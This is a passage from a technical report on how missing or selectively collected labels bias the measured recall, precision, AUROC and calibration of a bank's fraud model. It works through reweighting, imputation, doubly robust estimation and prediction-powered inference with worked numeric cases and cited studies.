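| Specificity | Flagged and unflagged legitimate payments | Unchanged | Can change |
| AUROC | High- and low-scoring payments, among frauds and among legitimate payments | Unchanged | Can change |
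| Precision | Fraudulent and legitimate payments, among those flagged | Changes | Can change, but not if only the flag matters |
| Calibration | Fraudulent and legitimate payments with the same score | Changes | Unchanged if the score already reflects those features |
| Accuracy | Right and wrong predictions | Changes unless recall equals specificity | Can change |

#### Labelling that depends on the label alone

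*A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix* (van Amsterdam, 2024) proves a version of the rule for recall, specificity and AUROC. It compares a model's performance in settings with different patients, such as a general practice and a hospital. The share of sick patients can differ between two settings without changing any of the three metrics, as long as sick patients have the same distribution of features in both settings, and so do healthy patients. The proof also works if one "setting" is the labelled cases and the other is all cases.

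Other metrics can be calculated from these. *Performance metrics in machine learning* (2026) recomputed a range of metrics while changing the share of positive cases and holding recall and specificity fixed. Accuracy, precision and the F1 score changed, but balanced accuracy, which is the average of recall and specificity, did not. F1 combines precision and recall, and in case C it falls from 0.59 to 0.44 even though recall is correct.

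AUROC is unaffected in case C, but it is not enough for the bank to report on its own, because it ignores calibration entirely (*Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*, 2025). The bank needs calibrated probabilities to decide, for instance, whether a payment's expected loss justifies the cost of phoning the customer.

The condition that labelling depends only on the label is also stricter than it sounds. Suppose 500 of the frauds are large and 500 are small, and the model catches 95% of the large ones and 65% of the small ones, for a recall of 0.80. If investigators finish 80% of the large cases and 20% of the small ones, the bank has labels for half of the frauds, exactly as in case C. But the model caught 445 of those 500 labelled frauds, so the measured recall is 0.89. The bank therefore needs to know whether the labelled frauds are typical of all frauds, as well as what share of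 frauds have labels.

The same difficulty arises whenever a yes-or-no label covers cases of different kinds or severity. Van Amsterdam acknowledges that it may be unrealistic to assume that only the share of sick patients changes, and cites evidence that the sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests vary with how common the disease is.

#### Labelling that depends on recorded features alone

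When labels are missing at random (MAR), dropping unlabelled payments preserves the fraud rate among payments with the same recorded features, so it does not affect calibration given those features. In a companion theorem, Van Amsterdam shows that a model whose predictions are exactly right for every combination of features remains calibrated when only the mix of features changes. He cautions that if the model's errors differ between kinds of case, its average calibration will generally change with the mix.

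For example, suppose that 500 of the 1,700 flagged payments have mismatched addresses and 400 of those are frauds. Of the other 1,200, 400 are also frauds. Analysts check all the mismatched payments and a random quarter of the others, and the log records which addresses matched. The labels are MAR, but the bank finds 500 frauds among 800 labelled payments, which gives a precision of 0.625 when the precision over all flagged payments is 0.47.

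A model that gives every flagged payment a score of 0.47 would now seem to underestimate fraud. A model that used the addresses, and gave payments with mismatched addresses 0.80 and the others 0.33, would still look calibrated, but its measured precision would be just as wrong if it flagged the same payments. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* makes the corresponding point about medical tests. The measured share of positive results that are correct is unbiased if doctors decide whom to check from the test result alone, but not if they also use other information about the patient.

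When labelling depends on both the features and the label, as in case D, dropping unlabelled cases can bias any metric in the table. Precision is correct in case D only because the bank labels every flagged payment.

### Is deletion safe only under MCAR?

Researchers often say that dropping incomplete cases biases results unless data are missing completely at random (MCAR). Dervovic and Cashmore write that a metric computed on the labelled cases will in general be biased unless labels are MCAR. In *Comparison of methods to handle missing values in a binary index test*, Juljugin, Stahlmann and Zapf (2026) say that complete-case analysis can ensure unbiased estimates only under MCAR, although their study deals with missing test results rather than missing labels.

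The statement is right as a guarantee covering every metric at once, but too strong as a claim about a particular metric. Precision is correct in case B and recall is correct in case C, although neither case is MCAR. Dervovic and Cashmore cite Williams's lecture notes, *Missing Data Part 1* (2015), for their version, but Williams is milder, warning that the remaining cases may not represent the population but also saying that deletion "often works well".

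Hughes, Heron and colleagues (2019) argue in *Accounting for missing data in statistical analyses* that complete-case analysis can be unbiased without MCAR, contrary to the "widespread belief that MCAR is required". They discuss regression, which estimates how an outcome depends on other variables. For most regression models, dropping incomplete cases causes no bias if the chance of being complete does not depend on the outcome once those variables are taken into account. For labels, this is the MAR condition, with those variables as the record.

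Hughes and colleagues explain that logistic regression, which models the odds of a yes-or-no outcome, also gives the right odds ratio if completeness depends only on the outcome. In the fraud table, the odds of fraud are 800 to 900 among flagged payments and 200 to 8,100 among the others, which gives an odds ratio of 36. The ratio is still 36 in case B, where labelling depends on the flag, and in case C, where it depends on fraud. In case D, where it depends on a combination of the two, the ratio drops to 7.2. A researcher could therefore safely delete unlabelled payments in cases B and C when measuring how strongly the flag is associated with fraud, but only in case C when measuring recall.

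Dervovic and Cashmore's own experiments fit this view better than the general statement does. They hid up to 30% of the test labels in six public datasets and varied the proportion of positives among the hidden labels, so whether a label was missing depended on the label itself but not on the features. Their method, which fills in missing labels using estimated probabilities, generally beat the labelled-only estimate in these MNAR tests, except on recall, where dropping the unlabelled cases did better.

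By the same rule, dropping unlabelled cases should also have given the right AUROC, but these experiments are a poor test of that. Even when labels were missing completely at random, the AUROC calculated from labelled cases alone was off by 0.098 on average, compared with 0.012 to 0.018 for the other metrics. That kind of missingness causes no bias, so the error must have had another source.

### A simulation of five labelling mechanisms

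Corbin, Baiocchi and Chen (2022), in *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates*, tested how dropping unlabelled cases affects several metrics. They generated 10,000 cases with two features each and made each case positive with a probability that depended on its features. Their model used that probability as its score, so it was perfectly calibrated. It still made mistakes, because a case with a 70% chance of being positive is negative 30% of the time. At a threshold of 0.5, its recall, specificity, precision and accuracy were all 0.75. Its AUROC was 0.84.

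They then hid labels in five ways. In one scenario, they kept a random half, and every metric stayed the same. In two others, the chance of keeping a label depended on how far the case was from the model's decision boundary, where the score is 0.5. Cases closer to the boundary are harder to predict. In the last two scenarios, they kept all labels of one class and half of the other.

| | All cases | Hard cases labelled more often | Easy cases labelled more often | All negatives, half of positives | All positives, half of negatives |
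|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Specificity | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Precision | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.85 | 0.61 | 0.86 |
| Accuracy | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| AUROC | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.84 |

When labelling depended on the features, the labels were MAR and every metric in the table was wrong. The same model had a measured AUROC of 0.68 when hard cases were more likely to be labelled and 0.91 when easy cases were. The first scenario can occur in practice, for instance when a model advises doctors to skip laboratory tests with predictable results. Precision was wrong here, unlike in case B, because the chance of a label also varied among the flagged cases. Those with scores just above 0.5, which are the most likely to be false alarms, were over-represented in the first scenario and under-represented in the second.

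When a case's chance of being labelled depended only on its label, the labels were MNAR and only precision changed in the table. The odds rule predicts the size of the change. A precision of 0.75 means odds of 3 to 1. Losing the labels of half the positives lowers the odds to 1.5 to 1, a precision of 0.60, and losing those of half the negatives raises the odds to 6 to 1, a precision of 0.86. Corbin and colleagues measured 0.61 and 0.86.

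Accuracy stayed at 0.75 in these two scenarios only because recall and specificity were equal. Accuracy is an average of the two, weighted by the shares of positive and negative cases:

accuracy = P(Y = 1) × recall + P(Y = 0) × specificity.

When recall and specificity are both 0.75, hiding half of the positives leaves accuracy at 0.75, because accuracy is a weighted average of the two and only the weights change. Corbin and colleagues point this out. In case C, where recall is 0.80 and specificity is 0.90, accuracy rises slightly, from 0.89 to 0.895. A model with a wider gap between recall and specificity would show a larger change. With a recall of 0.40, a specificity of 0.98 and equal numbers of positives and negatives, the true accuracy is 0.69. If half of the positives lost their labels and were dropped, the measured accuracy would be 0.79.

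Calibration followed the opposite pattern from AUROC. It stayed correct when labelling depended on the features, although the estimates were less precise at scores where few cases had labels. The model appeared to overestimate risk when half of the positives had no label, and to underestimate it when half of the negatives had none.

The simulation's set-up favours both of these results. Calibration survived feature-based labelling because the model's score already captured all the information the features held about the label. It might not survive if a real model overlooked a useful feature, such as mismatched addresses. Corbin and colleagues also conclude that recall, specificity and AUROC are unaffected when labels are missing not at random (MNAR), but in both of their MNAR scenarios, whether a case is labelled depends only on its true label. In case D, where labelling also depends on the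 flag, all three metrics are wrong.

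## Does filling in missing labels or reweighting the observed ones remove the bias?

When labels are missing at random (MAR), a bank can remove the bias completely by filling in the missing labels (imputation) or giving more weight to some of the labels it has. But the same corrections can give a worse answer than dropping the unlabelled payments if labels are missing not at random (MNAR).

Cases B and D show both outcomes. In case B, analysts check every flagged payment and a random tenth of the others. In case D, the bank has labels for every flagged payment, half of the missed frauds and a tenth of the unflagged legitimate payments. The fraud model's true recall is 0.80 in both cases, but the bank's estimate depends heavily on how it treats the unlabelled payments:

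| Treatment of unlabelled payments | Recall in case B | Recall in case D |
|---|---|---|
| Drop them | 0.976 | 0.889 |
| Count them all as legitimate | 0.976 | 0.889 |
| Give each one the average fraud rate of the labelled payments | 0.247 | 0.232 |
| Ask a second model that is right 95% of the time | 0.594 | 0.591 |
| Use the fraud model's own scores as probabilities | 0.80 | 0.742 |
| Reweight the labelled payments, assuming MAR | 0.80 | 0.467 |

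### Simple ways to fill in a label

The easiest method is to count every payment nobody complained about as legitimate. In case D, this labels another 7,390 payments as legitimate, although 100 of them are frauds. Recall stays at 0.889, the same as if the bank had dropped these payments, because recall is calculated only from known frauds and the bank has found no new ones.

Other metrics improve a lot, with specificity rising from 0.474 to 0.901 and accuracy from 0.617 to 0.90. Both end up very close to their true values because nearly all the unlabelled payments are legitimate. A bank that checked its method against only these two metrics would be reassured, but it would still believe that its model misses one fraud in nine when it misses one in five.

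Counting unlabelled payments as legitimate causes larger errors when some flagged payments are unlabelled too. In case C, the bank has labels for every legitimate payment and half of the frauds, so all 500 unlabelled payments are frauds. Counting them as legitimate gives a measured precision of 0.24, and dropping them gives 0.31. The true precision is 0.47.

Another method is to give every unlabelled payment the average fraud rate of the labelled ones. In case B that rate is 32%, because analysts check all the flagged payments and few of the others. Applying it to the 7,470 unlabelled payments adds about 2,400 imaginary missed frauds, and estimated recall falls to 0.247. This happens even though the labels are MAR, because the average ignores the flag that determined which payments were labelled.

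#### Using the model's own predictions

A bank could also fill in each missing label with the fraud model's own decision. The model then counts as right about every unlabelled payment, because the bank is comparing the model's decisions with themselves. With no labels at all, its measured accuracy would be 100%. Dervovic and Cashmore fill in labels this way only to work out the best possible value of a metric. In cases B and D, every unlabelled payment is unflagged, so the result is the same as counting them all as legitimate.

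Using the model's scores as probabilities is less crude. The model gives each unflagged payment a 2.4% chance of fraud, so the bank would expect 180 frauds among the 7,470 unlabelled payments in case B, which is the correct number and gives a recall of 0.80. Some monitoring methods use the same principle to estimate performance from scores alone.

The method works in case B only because the model is calibrated, which is one of the things the bank wants to check. If criminals invent a new scam and the model gives those payments low scores, the filled-in labels will contain very few of the new frauds, and measured recall will hardly change while true recall falls. Even with a calibrated model, the method gives a recall of 0.742 in case D. The scores reflect the fraud rate among all unflagged payments, but the rate is lower among the unlabelled ones because customers have already reported half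 of the unflagged fraud.

#### Using a second model or a language-model judge

Using a separate model to fill in missing labels avoids the most obvious circularity. Many operators of AI systems ask a language model to judge whether an answer was correct, since it is cheap and can label every case. Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference*, warn that operators cannot treat these judgements as ground truth. If the judge is imperfect, doing so may produce a narrow confidence interval around the wrong value.

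Rare outcomes make this worse. Suppose a second model recognises 90% of frauds and wrongly labels 5% of legitimate payments as fraudulent. It labels about 95% of the unlabelled payments in case D correctly. But it finds 90 of the 100 hidden frauds and adds about 365 false ones, because so many of the unlabelled payments are legitimate. The estimated recall is then 0.59, which is further from the truth than the 0.889 the bank gets by dropping the unlabelled payments.

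The second model may also make mistakes similar to the first's. If both were trained on the same past frauds, both may miss the same new scam. If the bank trains the second model on its current labelled payments, that training sample is itself distorted. In case D, 11% of the labelled unflagged payments are frauds, so a model trained on them would greatly overestimate the fraud rate among the unlabelled ones.

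### Inverse probability weighting

Inverse probability weighting leaves the unlabelled payments empty and lets labelled ones stand in for them. If the bank checks one unflagged payment in ten, each one it checks represents ten. The method has three steps:

1. For each kind of payment, find the chance of getting a label, π(X) = P(R = 1 | X). The bank may know it from its review policy. Otherwise it can estimate it from the records of all payments, because it always knows which ones have labels.
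2. Give each labelled payment a weight of 1 / π(X).
3. Compute the metric as usual, but add up weights instead of counting payments.

In case B, flagged payments have a weight of 1 and unflagged ones a weight of 10. The 800 flagged frauds count as 800, while the 20 labelled frauds that were missed count as 200, so recall is 800 / 1,000 = 0.80. The 810 unflagged legitimate payments count as 8,100, which restores specificity to 0.90 and accuracy to 0.89.

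To see why this works, let g be any quantity that depends on a payment's record and label, such as 1 for a missed fraud and 0 for anything else. The weighted average of g has the expected value

E[R × g / π(X)] = E[g × P(R = 1 | X, Y) / π(X)].

Under MAR, P(R = 1 | X, Y) equals π(X), so the fraction is 1 and only the true average of g is left. Under MNAR, the fraction is above 1 for some payments and below 1 for others.

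#### Why the weights make case D worse

In case D, the bank sees labels for 910 of its 8,300 unflagged payments, or 11.0%. If it assumes the other labels are missing at random (MAR), it gives each labelled payment a weight of 8,300 / 910 = 9.12. The 100 missed frauds with labels then count as 912, and estimated recall is 800 / 1,712 = 0.467. Reweighting moves the estimate from 0.09 too high to 0.33 too low.

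The two kinds of unflagged payment need different weights. Half of the missed frauds have labels, so each labelled one should have a weight of 2. A tenth of the legitimate payments have labels, so each labelled one should have a weight of 10. The bank can see only the average labelling rate across both kinds, which is close to the rate for legitimate payments because there are so many more of them. It therefore treats each missed fraud that a customer reported as a sign of about eight more that nobody reported.

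Reweighting can reduce the bias even when labels are MNAR. Suppose the bank had labels for 15% of the missed frauds and 10% of the unflagged legitimate payments. Dropping the unlabelled payments would give a recall of 0.964, while reweighting would give 0.730, which is closer to the true recall of 0.80. With these numbers, reweighting gives the closer estimate as long as missed frauds are less than about 2.2 times as likely to be labelled as unflagged legitimate payments. In case D they are five times as likely.

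The bank could correct its estimate if it knew that missed frauds are five times as likely to get a label as legitimate unflagged payments. *Verification Bias* (Alonzo, 2014), a review of the same problem in medical tests, describes a method for this situation that Zhou published in 1993. With that ratio, the only labelling rates that account for all 8,300 unflagged payments are 50% for missed frauds and 10% for legitimate payments, which gives a recall of 0.80. But Alonzo notes that analysts do not usually know this ratio and may find it difficult to estimate.

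#### Overlap and variance

Weighting fails without overlap, which requires every kind of case to have some chance of being labelled. If analysts check only flagged payments, unflagged ones have π(X) = 0, and there are no labelled examples of them to weight. Software may not report an error, and because every labelled fraud was flagged, it returns a recall of 1.00.

A very small chance of being labelled is also a problem, because a few cases then carry most of the weight. In case B the bank checks 830 unflagged payments and expects to find 20 frauds. It will usually find between 12 and 28, which gives a recall between about 0.74 and 0.87. If it checked only 83, it would expect to find two frauds, each with a weight of 100. About 13% of the time it would find none and report a recall of 1.00, and about 14% of the time it would find four or more and report 0.67 or less. The estimated number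 of missed frauds would still be unbiased, but a single month's figure would be of little use.

Ulichney and Coston (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, saw this when they estimated how well a model trained at one hospital would perform at others. They used laboratory results that existed only for patients whose doctors had ordered the test. Plain weighting gave relatively wide confidence intervals across hospitals and outcomes. The weights also had to adjust for differences between the hospitals' patients, which is another reason a few patients could dominate the result.

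### The same correction in medicine

Colin Begg and Robert Greenes published an equivalent correction for diagnostic tests in 1983. Let q be the share of patients who test positive, d₁ the disease rate among them, and d₀ the disease rate among patients who test negative. By Bayes' theorem, the test's sensitivity (its recall) is

q × d₁ / (q × d₁ + (1 − q) × d₀).

Every patient has a test result, so the researcher can calculate q from all patients. The disease rates d₁ and d₀ have to come from the patients whose disease status is known. Under MAR, these rates also hold for the other patients with the same test result.

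For the bank in case B, 17% of payments are flagged, and 47% of those are frauds. Of the 83% that are unflagged, 2.4% are frauds. By the formula, the share of frauds that are flagged is 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.02) = 0.80. Alonzo works through the same table at a tenth of the size, with 1,000 patients, and finds the same distortion before the correction.

The correction can be seen as imputation or as weighting. *Statistical methods for evaluating the fine needle aspiration cytology procedure* describes it as estimating how many unchecked patients have the disease, then computing accuracy as if all patients had been checked. In case B, this adds an estimated 180 frauds to the 20 that analysts found, for a total of 200. Weighting gives the same total by multiplying the 20 by 10. *Bayesian Estimation of Combined Accuracy for Tests with Verification Bias* describes inverse weighting as a way to build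 an "imputed data table".

#### A heart test whose sensitivity fell from 74% to 24%

The correction can change a result greatly. Alonzo applies it to a 2005 study of stress echocardiography, an ultrasound of the heart under exertion, in 487 emergency patients with chest pain. Doctors used angiography, an X-ray of the heart's arteries, to check for coronary artery disease in 62.5% of the patients who tested positive but only 6.9% of those who tested negative.

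| | Tested positive | Tested negative |
|---|---|---|
| Disease confirmed | 43 | 15 |
| Disease ruled out | 7 | 13 |
| No angiography | 30 | 379 |

Among patients who had an angiography, the test's sensitivity was 74% (43/58) and its specificity was 65%. After the correction, sensitivity was 24% and specificity was 94%.

The new sensitivity depends almost entirely on the 28 patients who tested negative and still had an angiography. Of these, 15 (54%) had the disease, and the correction applies this rate to the 379 others who tested negative. That is reasonable if doctors chose the 28 without considering other signs of disease. But doctors who order an invasive procedure after a negative test may well have had another reason to suspect disease. In that case, the 379 were less likely to have it than the 28, and the correction is too large, as it is in case D. If only 10% of the 379 had the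 disease, sensitivity would be about 57%. The uncorrected 74% is hard to defend, and the corrected 24% is also hard to defend without knowing why doctors chose the 28.

#### What agreement between corrections means

Arifin and Yusof (2025), in *Partial verification bias correction using scaled inverse probability resampling*, compared Begg and Greenes's correction, inverse weighting, multiple imputation and two new methods of their own. They used simulated diagnostic studies of 200 and 1,000 patients, in which doctors checked 80% of the positive tests and 40% of the negative ones. The new methods draw patients repeatedly from the checked group, with probabilities proportional to their inverse weights, until the sample is as large as the whole study. The new methods gave results comparable to those of the established ones.

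All of these methods assume MAR, which held in the simulation because whether a case was labelled depended only on its test result. The new methods also agreed with the established ones on two real clinical datasets, where nobody knows whether MAR holds. Agreement among several MAR methods on real data suggests that the calculations are sound, but it is not evidence that labels are MAR, because an MNAR process would bias all of their estimates in much the same way.

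### Doubly robust estimation

Weighting requires a correct model of who gets a label, and imputation requires a correct model of the label itself. Doubly robust estimation combines the two so that only one has to be correct. Let ρ(X) be the predicted chance that a payment is fraudulent. The estimated number of frauds in a group of payments is

sum of ρ(X) over all payments + sum of (Y − ρ(X)) / π(X) over labelled payments.

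The first part fills in a prediction for every payment. The second part measures how wrong those predictions are for labelled payments, weights the errors to represent the whole group, and adds them back.

Suppose that in case B the bank wrongly predicts a fraud rate of 1% among its 8,300 unflagged payments, or 83 frauds. That rate predicts 8.3 frauds among the 830 payments it checked, but analysts found 20. Because analysts checked one payment in ten, the bank multiplies the shortfall of 11.7 by 10 and adds the resulting 117 to the predicted 83, which gives the correct total of 200. Now suppose the bank predicts the correct fraud rate of 2.4% but mistakenly believes that analysts checked one payment in five. The predictions already add up to 200, and there is no shortfall to multiply by the wrong weight. If the bank makes both mistakes, it estimates about 142 missed frauds and a recall of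 0.85.

Alonzo reports that he and Margaret Pepe recommended this approach for diagnostic tests, after showing that a wrong labelling model biases weighting and a wrong disease model biases imputation. But the name can mislead, because the method protects against a mistake in only one of the two models, and both assume MAR. In case D the bank can fit the labelled data perfectly, with a fraud rate of 11.0% and a labelling rate of 11.0% among unflagged payments. The predictions add up to 912 missed frauds, there is no shortfall among the labelled payments, and estimated recall is again 0.467.

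Ulichney and Coston tested a doubly robust estimator of a fixed model's average error. They used real patient records from intensive care units but simulated the outcomes and which of them were observed, so they knew the model's true average error. When labelling depended on recorded features, their estimator had the least bias of the four they compared at each of the three hospitals whose patients differed from those at the training hospital. In a separate simulation, they let labelling depend on a hidden variable that also affected the outcome. The doubly robust estimator and plain weighting did best when this dependence was mild or moderate, but every estimator became more biased as it grew.

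### Multiple imputation

Filling in each label once hides how uncertain the guess was. Multiple imputation fills in the labels many times at random, computes the metric each time, and uses the spread of the results to show the uncertainty. Dervovic and Cashmore apply this to the evaluation of classifiers, models that sort cases into two classes. Their algorithm takes the metric, the known labels, a probability pᵢ for each unlabelled case i, and a number of repetitions B. It then works as follows:

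1. For each unlabelled case, draw a label at random, which is 1 with probability pᵢ and 0 otherwise.
2. Put the drawn labels together with the known ones to make a complete set.
3. Compute the metric on the complete set and store the result.
4. Repeat until there are B results.

The method produces a distribution of plausible values for the metric. For accuracy, precision, recall and F1, this distribution is provably close to a normal curve under certain conditions. A faster version calculates the curve's mean and variance directly instead of drawing labels.

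Suppose the bank uses 0.024 as the probability for every unflagged payment. In case B, 95% of the recall results lie between about 0.78 and 0.82, around the true value of 0.80. In case D, they lie between about 0.72 and 0.76, a range that is just as narrow but excludes the true value. The width of these ranges reflects chance in drawing the labels, but not the possibility that 0.024 is the wrong probability.

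#### Where the probabilities come from

Dervovic and Cashmore define pᵢ as the probability of a positive label given the case's features and given that its label is missing. Knowing that the label is missing doesn't change this probability under MAR, so an analyst can learn it from labelled cases. Under MNAR it does change the probability, by an amount the analyst can't determine from those cases.

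In their experiments, they obtained the probabilities from a calibrator, a procedure that converts a model's raw scores into probabilities that match observed frequencies. They fitted it on fully labelled training data. A bank that has never had a complete set of labels could not do the same. If it fitted a calibrator on the labelled payments of case D, it would use a probability of 0.11 for unflagged payments instead of 0.024, and its recall would centre on 0.467 instead of 0.742.

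#### Results when labels were missing completely at random

Dervovic and Cashmore used six public datasets on subjects including income, credit, diabetes and video game results. They split each dataset into ten parts and used nine to train a classifier and fit the calibrator. They then hid 10%, 20% or 30% of the labels in the tenth part and tried to recover the metric that all the labels would have given. They took the hidden labels from each half of the test part in turn, which gave 20 trials per dataset, or 120 in all.

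The table shows the average error with 30% of labels missing completely at random (MCAR), using the normal-curve version of the method.

| Treatment of missing labels | Precision | Recall | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drop them | 0.018 | 0.015 | 0.012 | 0.098 |
| Impute with calibrated probabilities | 0.015 | 0.011 | 0.008 | 0.010 |
| Impute with the share of positives in the training data | 0.063 | 0.061 | 0.036 | 0.078 |
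| Impute with a probability of 1/2 | 0.045 | 0.103 | 0.075 | 0.118 |

Under MCAR, calibrated imputation reduced the average accuracy error by about a third compared with dropping the unlabelled cases. Dropping cases causes no bias under MCAR, so the gain comes from less random error, which imputation achieves by using the unlabelled cases' features and scores. Poor imputation had a much larger effect in the other direction, and using a probability of 1/2 for every missing label made the accuracy error about six times as large as dropping the cases did.

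The AUROC error of 0.098 from dropping cases is suspicious because it is much larger than the others and hardly changed with the amount of missing data. The 90% confidence interval for the average AUROC error was 0.093 to 0.107 with 10% of labels missing and 0.091 to 0.106 with 30% missing. Over the same range, the error in accuracy roughly doubled, as expected with fewer labels.

An error that stays the same however many labels are missing probably does not come from the missing labels. The experiment may instead have calculated the two AUROC values it compared in different ways. For example, computing AUROC from yes-or-no predictions instead of scores usually gives a lower value, because it discards the ranking among cases with the same prediction. Whatever the cause, the apparent improvement from 0.098 to 0.010 is not good evidence that imputation improves AUROC estimates.

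#### Results when labels were missing not at random

When Dervovic and Cashmore made missingness depend on the label, with 10% to 90% of the hidden labels positive, every method did worse than when labels were missing completely at random (MCAR). Calibrated imputation generally still did better than dropping the unlabelled cases, though by a smaller margin than under MCAR. The exception was recall, where dropping them did better.

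They explain that when few of the hidden labels are positive, the calibrator predicts too many positives. This inflates the estimated total number of positives proportionally more than the number the model caught, so the recall estimate is too low. Dropping the unlabelled cases worked well because whether a case was labelled depended only on its true label. Recall is unbiased under that condition, so there was no bias for imputation to correct.

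Case C shows the same trade-off, in which filling in labels makes one metric more accurate and another less accurate. All 500 unlabelled payments are frauds, and the model flagged 400 of them. Imputing with calibrated probabilities labels only about 190 of the 500 as frauds, nearly all of which the model flagged. Precision rises from 0.31 to 0.35, still below the true value of 0.47. Recall, which was correct at 0.80, rises to 0.85.

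Dervovic and Cashmore describe the resulting distributions in their abstract as generally correct even under MNAR. Their tests support this only under fairly favourable conditions, with at most 30% of labels missing, labelling that did not also depend on the features, and a calibrator fitted on complete data. In cases B and D, about three quarters of the labels are missing. Dervovic and Cashmore advise users to test the method on their own application before relying on it.

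Medical statisticians had already used multiple imputation for the same purpose. Alonzo describes a 2006 proposal by Ofer Harel and Xiao-Hua Zhou, who concluded that it was better than Begg and Greenes's correction, but other researchers later found computational errors in their work. Researchers who compared the two methods again in 2011 found that they gave similar results when the reason for missing labels was straightforward, and recommended multiple imputation when the reason was more complicated or unknown. But standard multiple imputation can still be biased under MNAR.

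### Prediction-powered inference

Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced prediction-powered inference in 2023. It uses a second model's predictions for every case, then corrects them with a smaller set of real labels. Song and colleagues list evaluating language models among its main uses, because human ratings are expensive and a language-model judge is cheap.

To estimate an average, let Ŷᵢ be the guess for case i, n the number of cases and m the number of labelled ones. A common version of the estimate is

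(sum of Ŷᵢ over all cases) / n + (sum of (Yᵢ − Ŷᵢ) over labelled cases) / m.

Suppose a chatbot has given 100,000 answers and a language-model judge accepts 93% of them. People check a random audit sample of 1,000 answers. The judge accepted 930 of these and people accept 890, so the judge's acceptance rate is four percentage points too high. The estimated accuracy is 0.93 − 0.04 = 0.89.

This works even with a poor judge, because the operator can measure its errors on the random sample, but poorer guesses add less precision. If the judge gave every answer the same mark, its guesses would cancel out and leave the average of the labelled cases, just as if the operator had dropped the rest. Very poor guesses can make the estimate less precise than that average. Song and colleagues describe a refinement, PPI++, that reduces the influence of unhelpful guesses, although it does not always help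 when there are few labels. They cite a result that, with 100 labels and normally distributed data, PPI++ beats dropping the unlabelled cases only if the guesses' correlation with the truth is above about 0.10.

#### The assumption behind the correction

The correction works only if the judge makes the same average error on labelled and unlabelled cases. Suppose people check 1,000 answers that users reported as bad, instead of a random 1,000. The judge accepts 900 of them and people accept 700. The operator would subtract 20 percentage points and estimate an accuracy of 0.73, although neither the chatbot nor the judge has changed.

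The formula closely resembles the doubly robust one. Song and colleagues explain that the standard method in effect uses the same labelling probability, m / n, for every case. It therefore assumes MCAR and can be wrong even when labels are MAR. Newer versions give labelled cases different weights, so they can handle MAR if there is overlap.

The guesses also have to come from a model that was not trained on the labels used to correct them. Otherwise the model looks more accurate on those cases than it is on others. Song and colleagues trained a model on 1,000 outside labels plus the 1,000 labels they also used for correction. For some quantities, intervals that should have contained the true value 90% of the time did so only about half the time. An operator can avoid the problem by training on separate data, or by splitting the labels into parts and making the guesses for each part with a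 model trained on the others.

#### A test with housing prices

Song and colleagues tested several versions of the method by estimating how strongly housing prices are related to local income, night-time lighting and road length. The dataset has 46,418 observations and contains both the actual prices and predictions of them from satellite images, so they could hide most of the actual prices and compare each method's results with the correct answer.

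They first revealed 1,000 prices at random and repeated this 500 times. Standard prediction-powered inference and PPI++ both had essentially no bias, and their confidence intervals were narrower than those from the labelled cases alone.

Song and colleagues then made the chance of revealing a price depend on the price. Observations above a cutoff, set at either the 60th or the 80th percentile of price, were two, five or ten times as likely to have a label as the rest. They compared five versions of prediction-powered inference with dropping the unlabelled cases, and all six methods gave biased results. The bias generally grew as labelling favoured expensive housing more strongly. Estimates were occasionally close to the truth, which they attribute to coincidence.

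The cause of this failure also applies to estimates of a fraud model's recall, but the sizes of the errors do not, because the experiment measured relationships between variables instead of a classifier's performance. All five versions use labelled cases to estimate how to correct the predictions, so when expensive housing is over-represented among those cases, its prediction errors are too. Improving the satellite model would reduce the prediction errors, but the correction for any that remained would still be based on the wrong mix of housing.

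## Can missing labels cause a false alarm or hide a real decline?

Monitoring compares a metric with its own past values. A bank that measures a recall of 0.889 when the true recall is 0.80 may still notice the model getting worse if the measurement is wrong in the same way every month. The comparison becomes unreliable when the labelling mechanism changes, because the bank measures recall only on labelled payments and can mistake a change in which payments get labelled for a change in the model.

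### A stable bias and a changing one

In case D, the bank has labels for every flagged payment and for the half of the missed frauds that customers report. The table shows what the bank would measure after each of three changes, with 1,000 frauds each time.

| | Frauds caught | Frauds missed | Share of missed frauds reported | True recall | Measured recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 800 | 200 | 50% | 0.80 | 0.889 |
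| Model declines, reporting steady | 700 | 300 | 50% | 0.70 | 0.824 |
| Model steady, reporting rises | 800 | 200 | 90% | 0.80 | 0.816 |
| Model declines, reporting falls | 700 | 300 | 20% | 0.70 | 0.921 |

When the model declines but customers still report half of the missed frauds, measured recall falls too. By the odds rule, the measured odds stay at twice the true odds, so they fall from 8 to 4.67 as the true odds fall from 4 to 2.33.

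However, measured recall drops by only 6.5 percentage points, while true recall drops by 10. In case B, where analysts check only a tenth of the unflagged payments, the same decline would lower measured recall by less than two points, from 0.976 to 0.959. An alarm set to go off at a five-point drop would not go off.

The third row shows a false alarm. Reporting might rise from 50% to 90% because the bank's app starts notifying cardholders of every payment. Measured recall then falls to 0.816, slightly lower than after the real decline in the row above, although the model is as good as before. In the last row, the model gets worse but measured recall rises. If reporting had fallen to 29% instead of 20%, measured recall would have stayed at 0.889.

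The bank also can't tell from the counts whether recall has really declined. After the rise in reporting, it has 800 caught frauds and 180 missed frauds that were reported. That fits 200 missed frauds with 90% reported, but it also fits 360 missed frauds with 50% reported, which would mean a true recall of 0.69.

A change in the bank's own review policy is easier to handle. If analysts in case B start checking a fifth of the unflagged payments, measured recall falls from 0.976 to 0.952. The bank knows the review rates before and after the change, so it can reweight each month's labels and estimate recall as 0.80 in both periods.

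Some changes in labelling make measured precision wrong but not measured recall. If investigators who used to finish every fraud case fall behind and finish a random half, the bank ends up in this situation, case C. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (Prati and de Faria, 2026) simulated an equivalent change by cutting the share of positive cases from 50% to 5% without altering the model. F1 fell from 0.85 to 0.36, but recall and specificity moved by less than 0.01. In other simulations, changing the share of positives raised the proportion of runs in which a standard alarm based on the error rate gave false alarms by up to 70 percentage points. Alarms that tracked recall and specificity, with a separate memory for each class, showed no such increase. However, they would not protect a bank from a jump in customer reports, because that changes measured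 recall.

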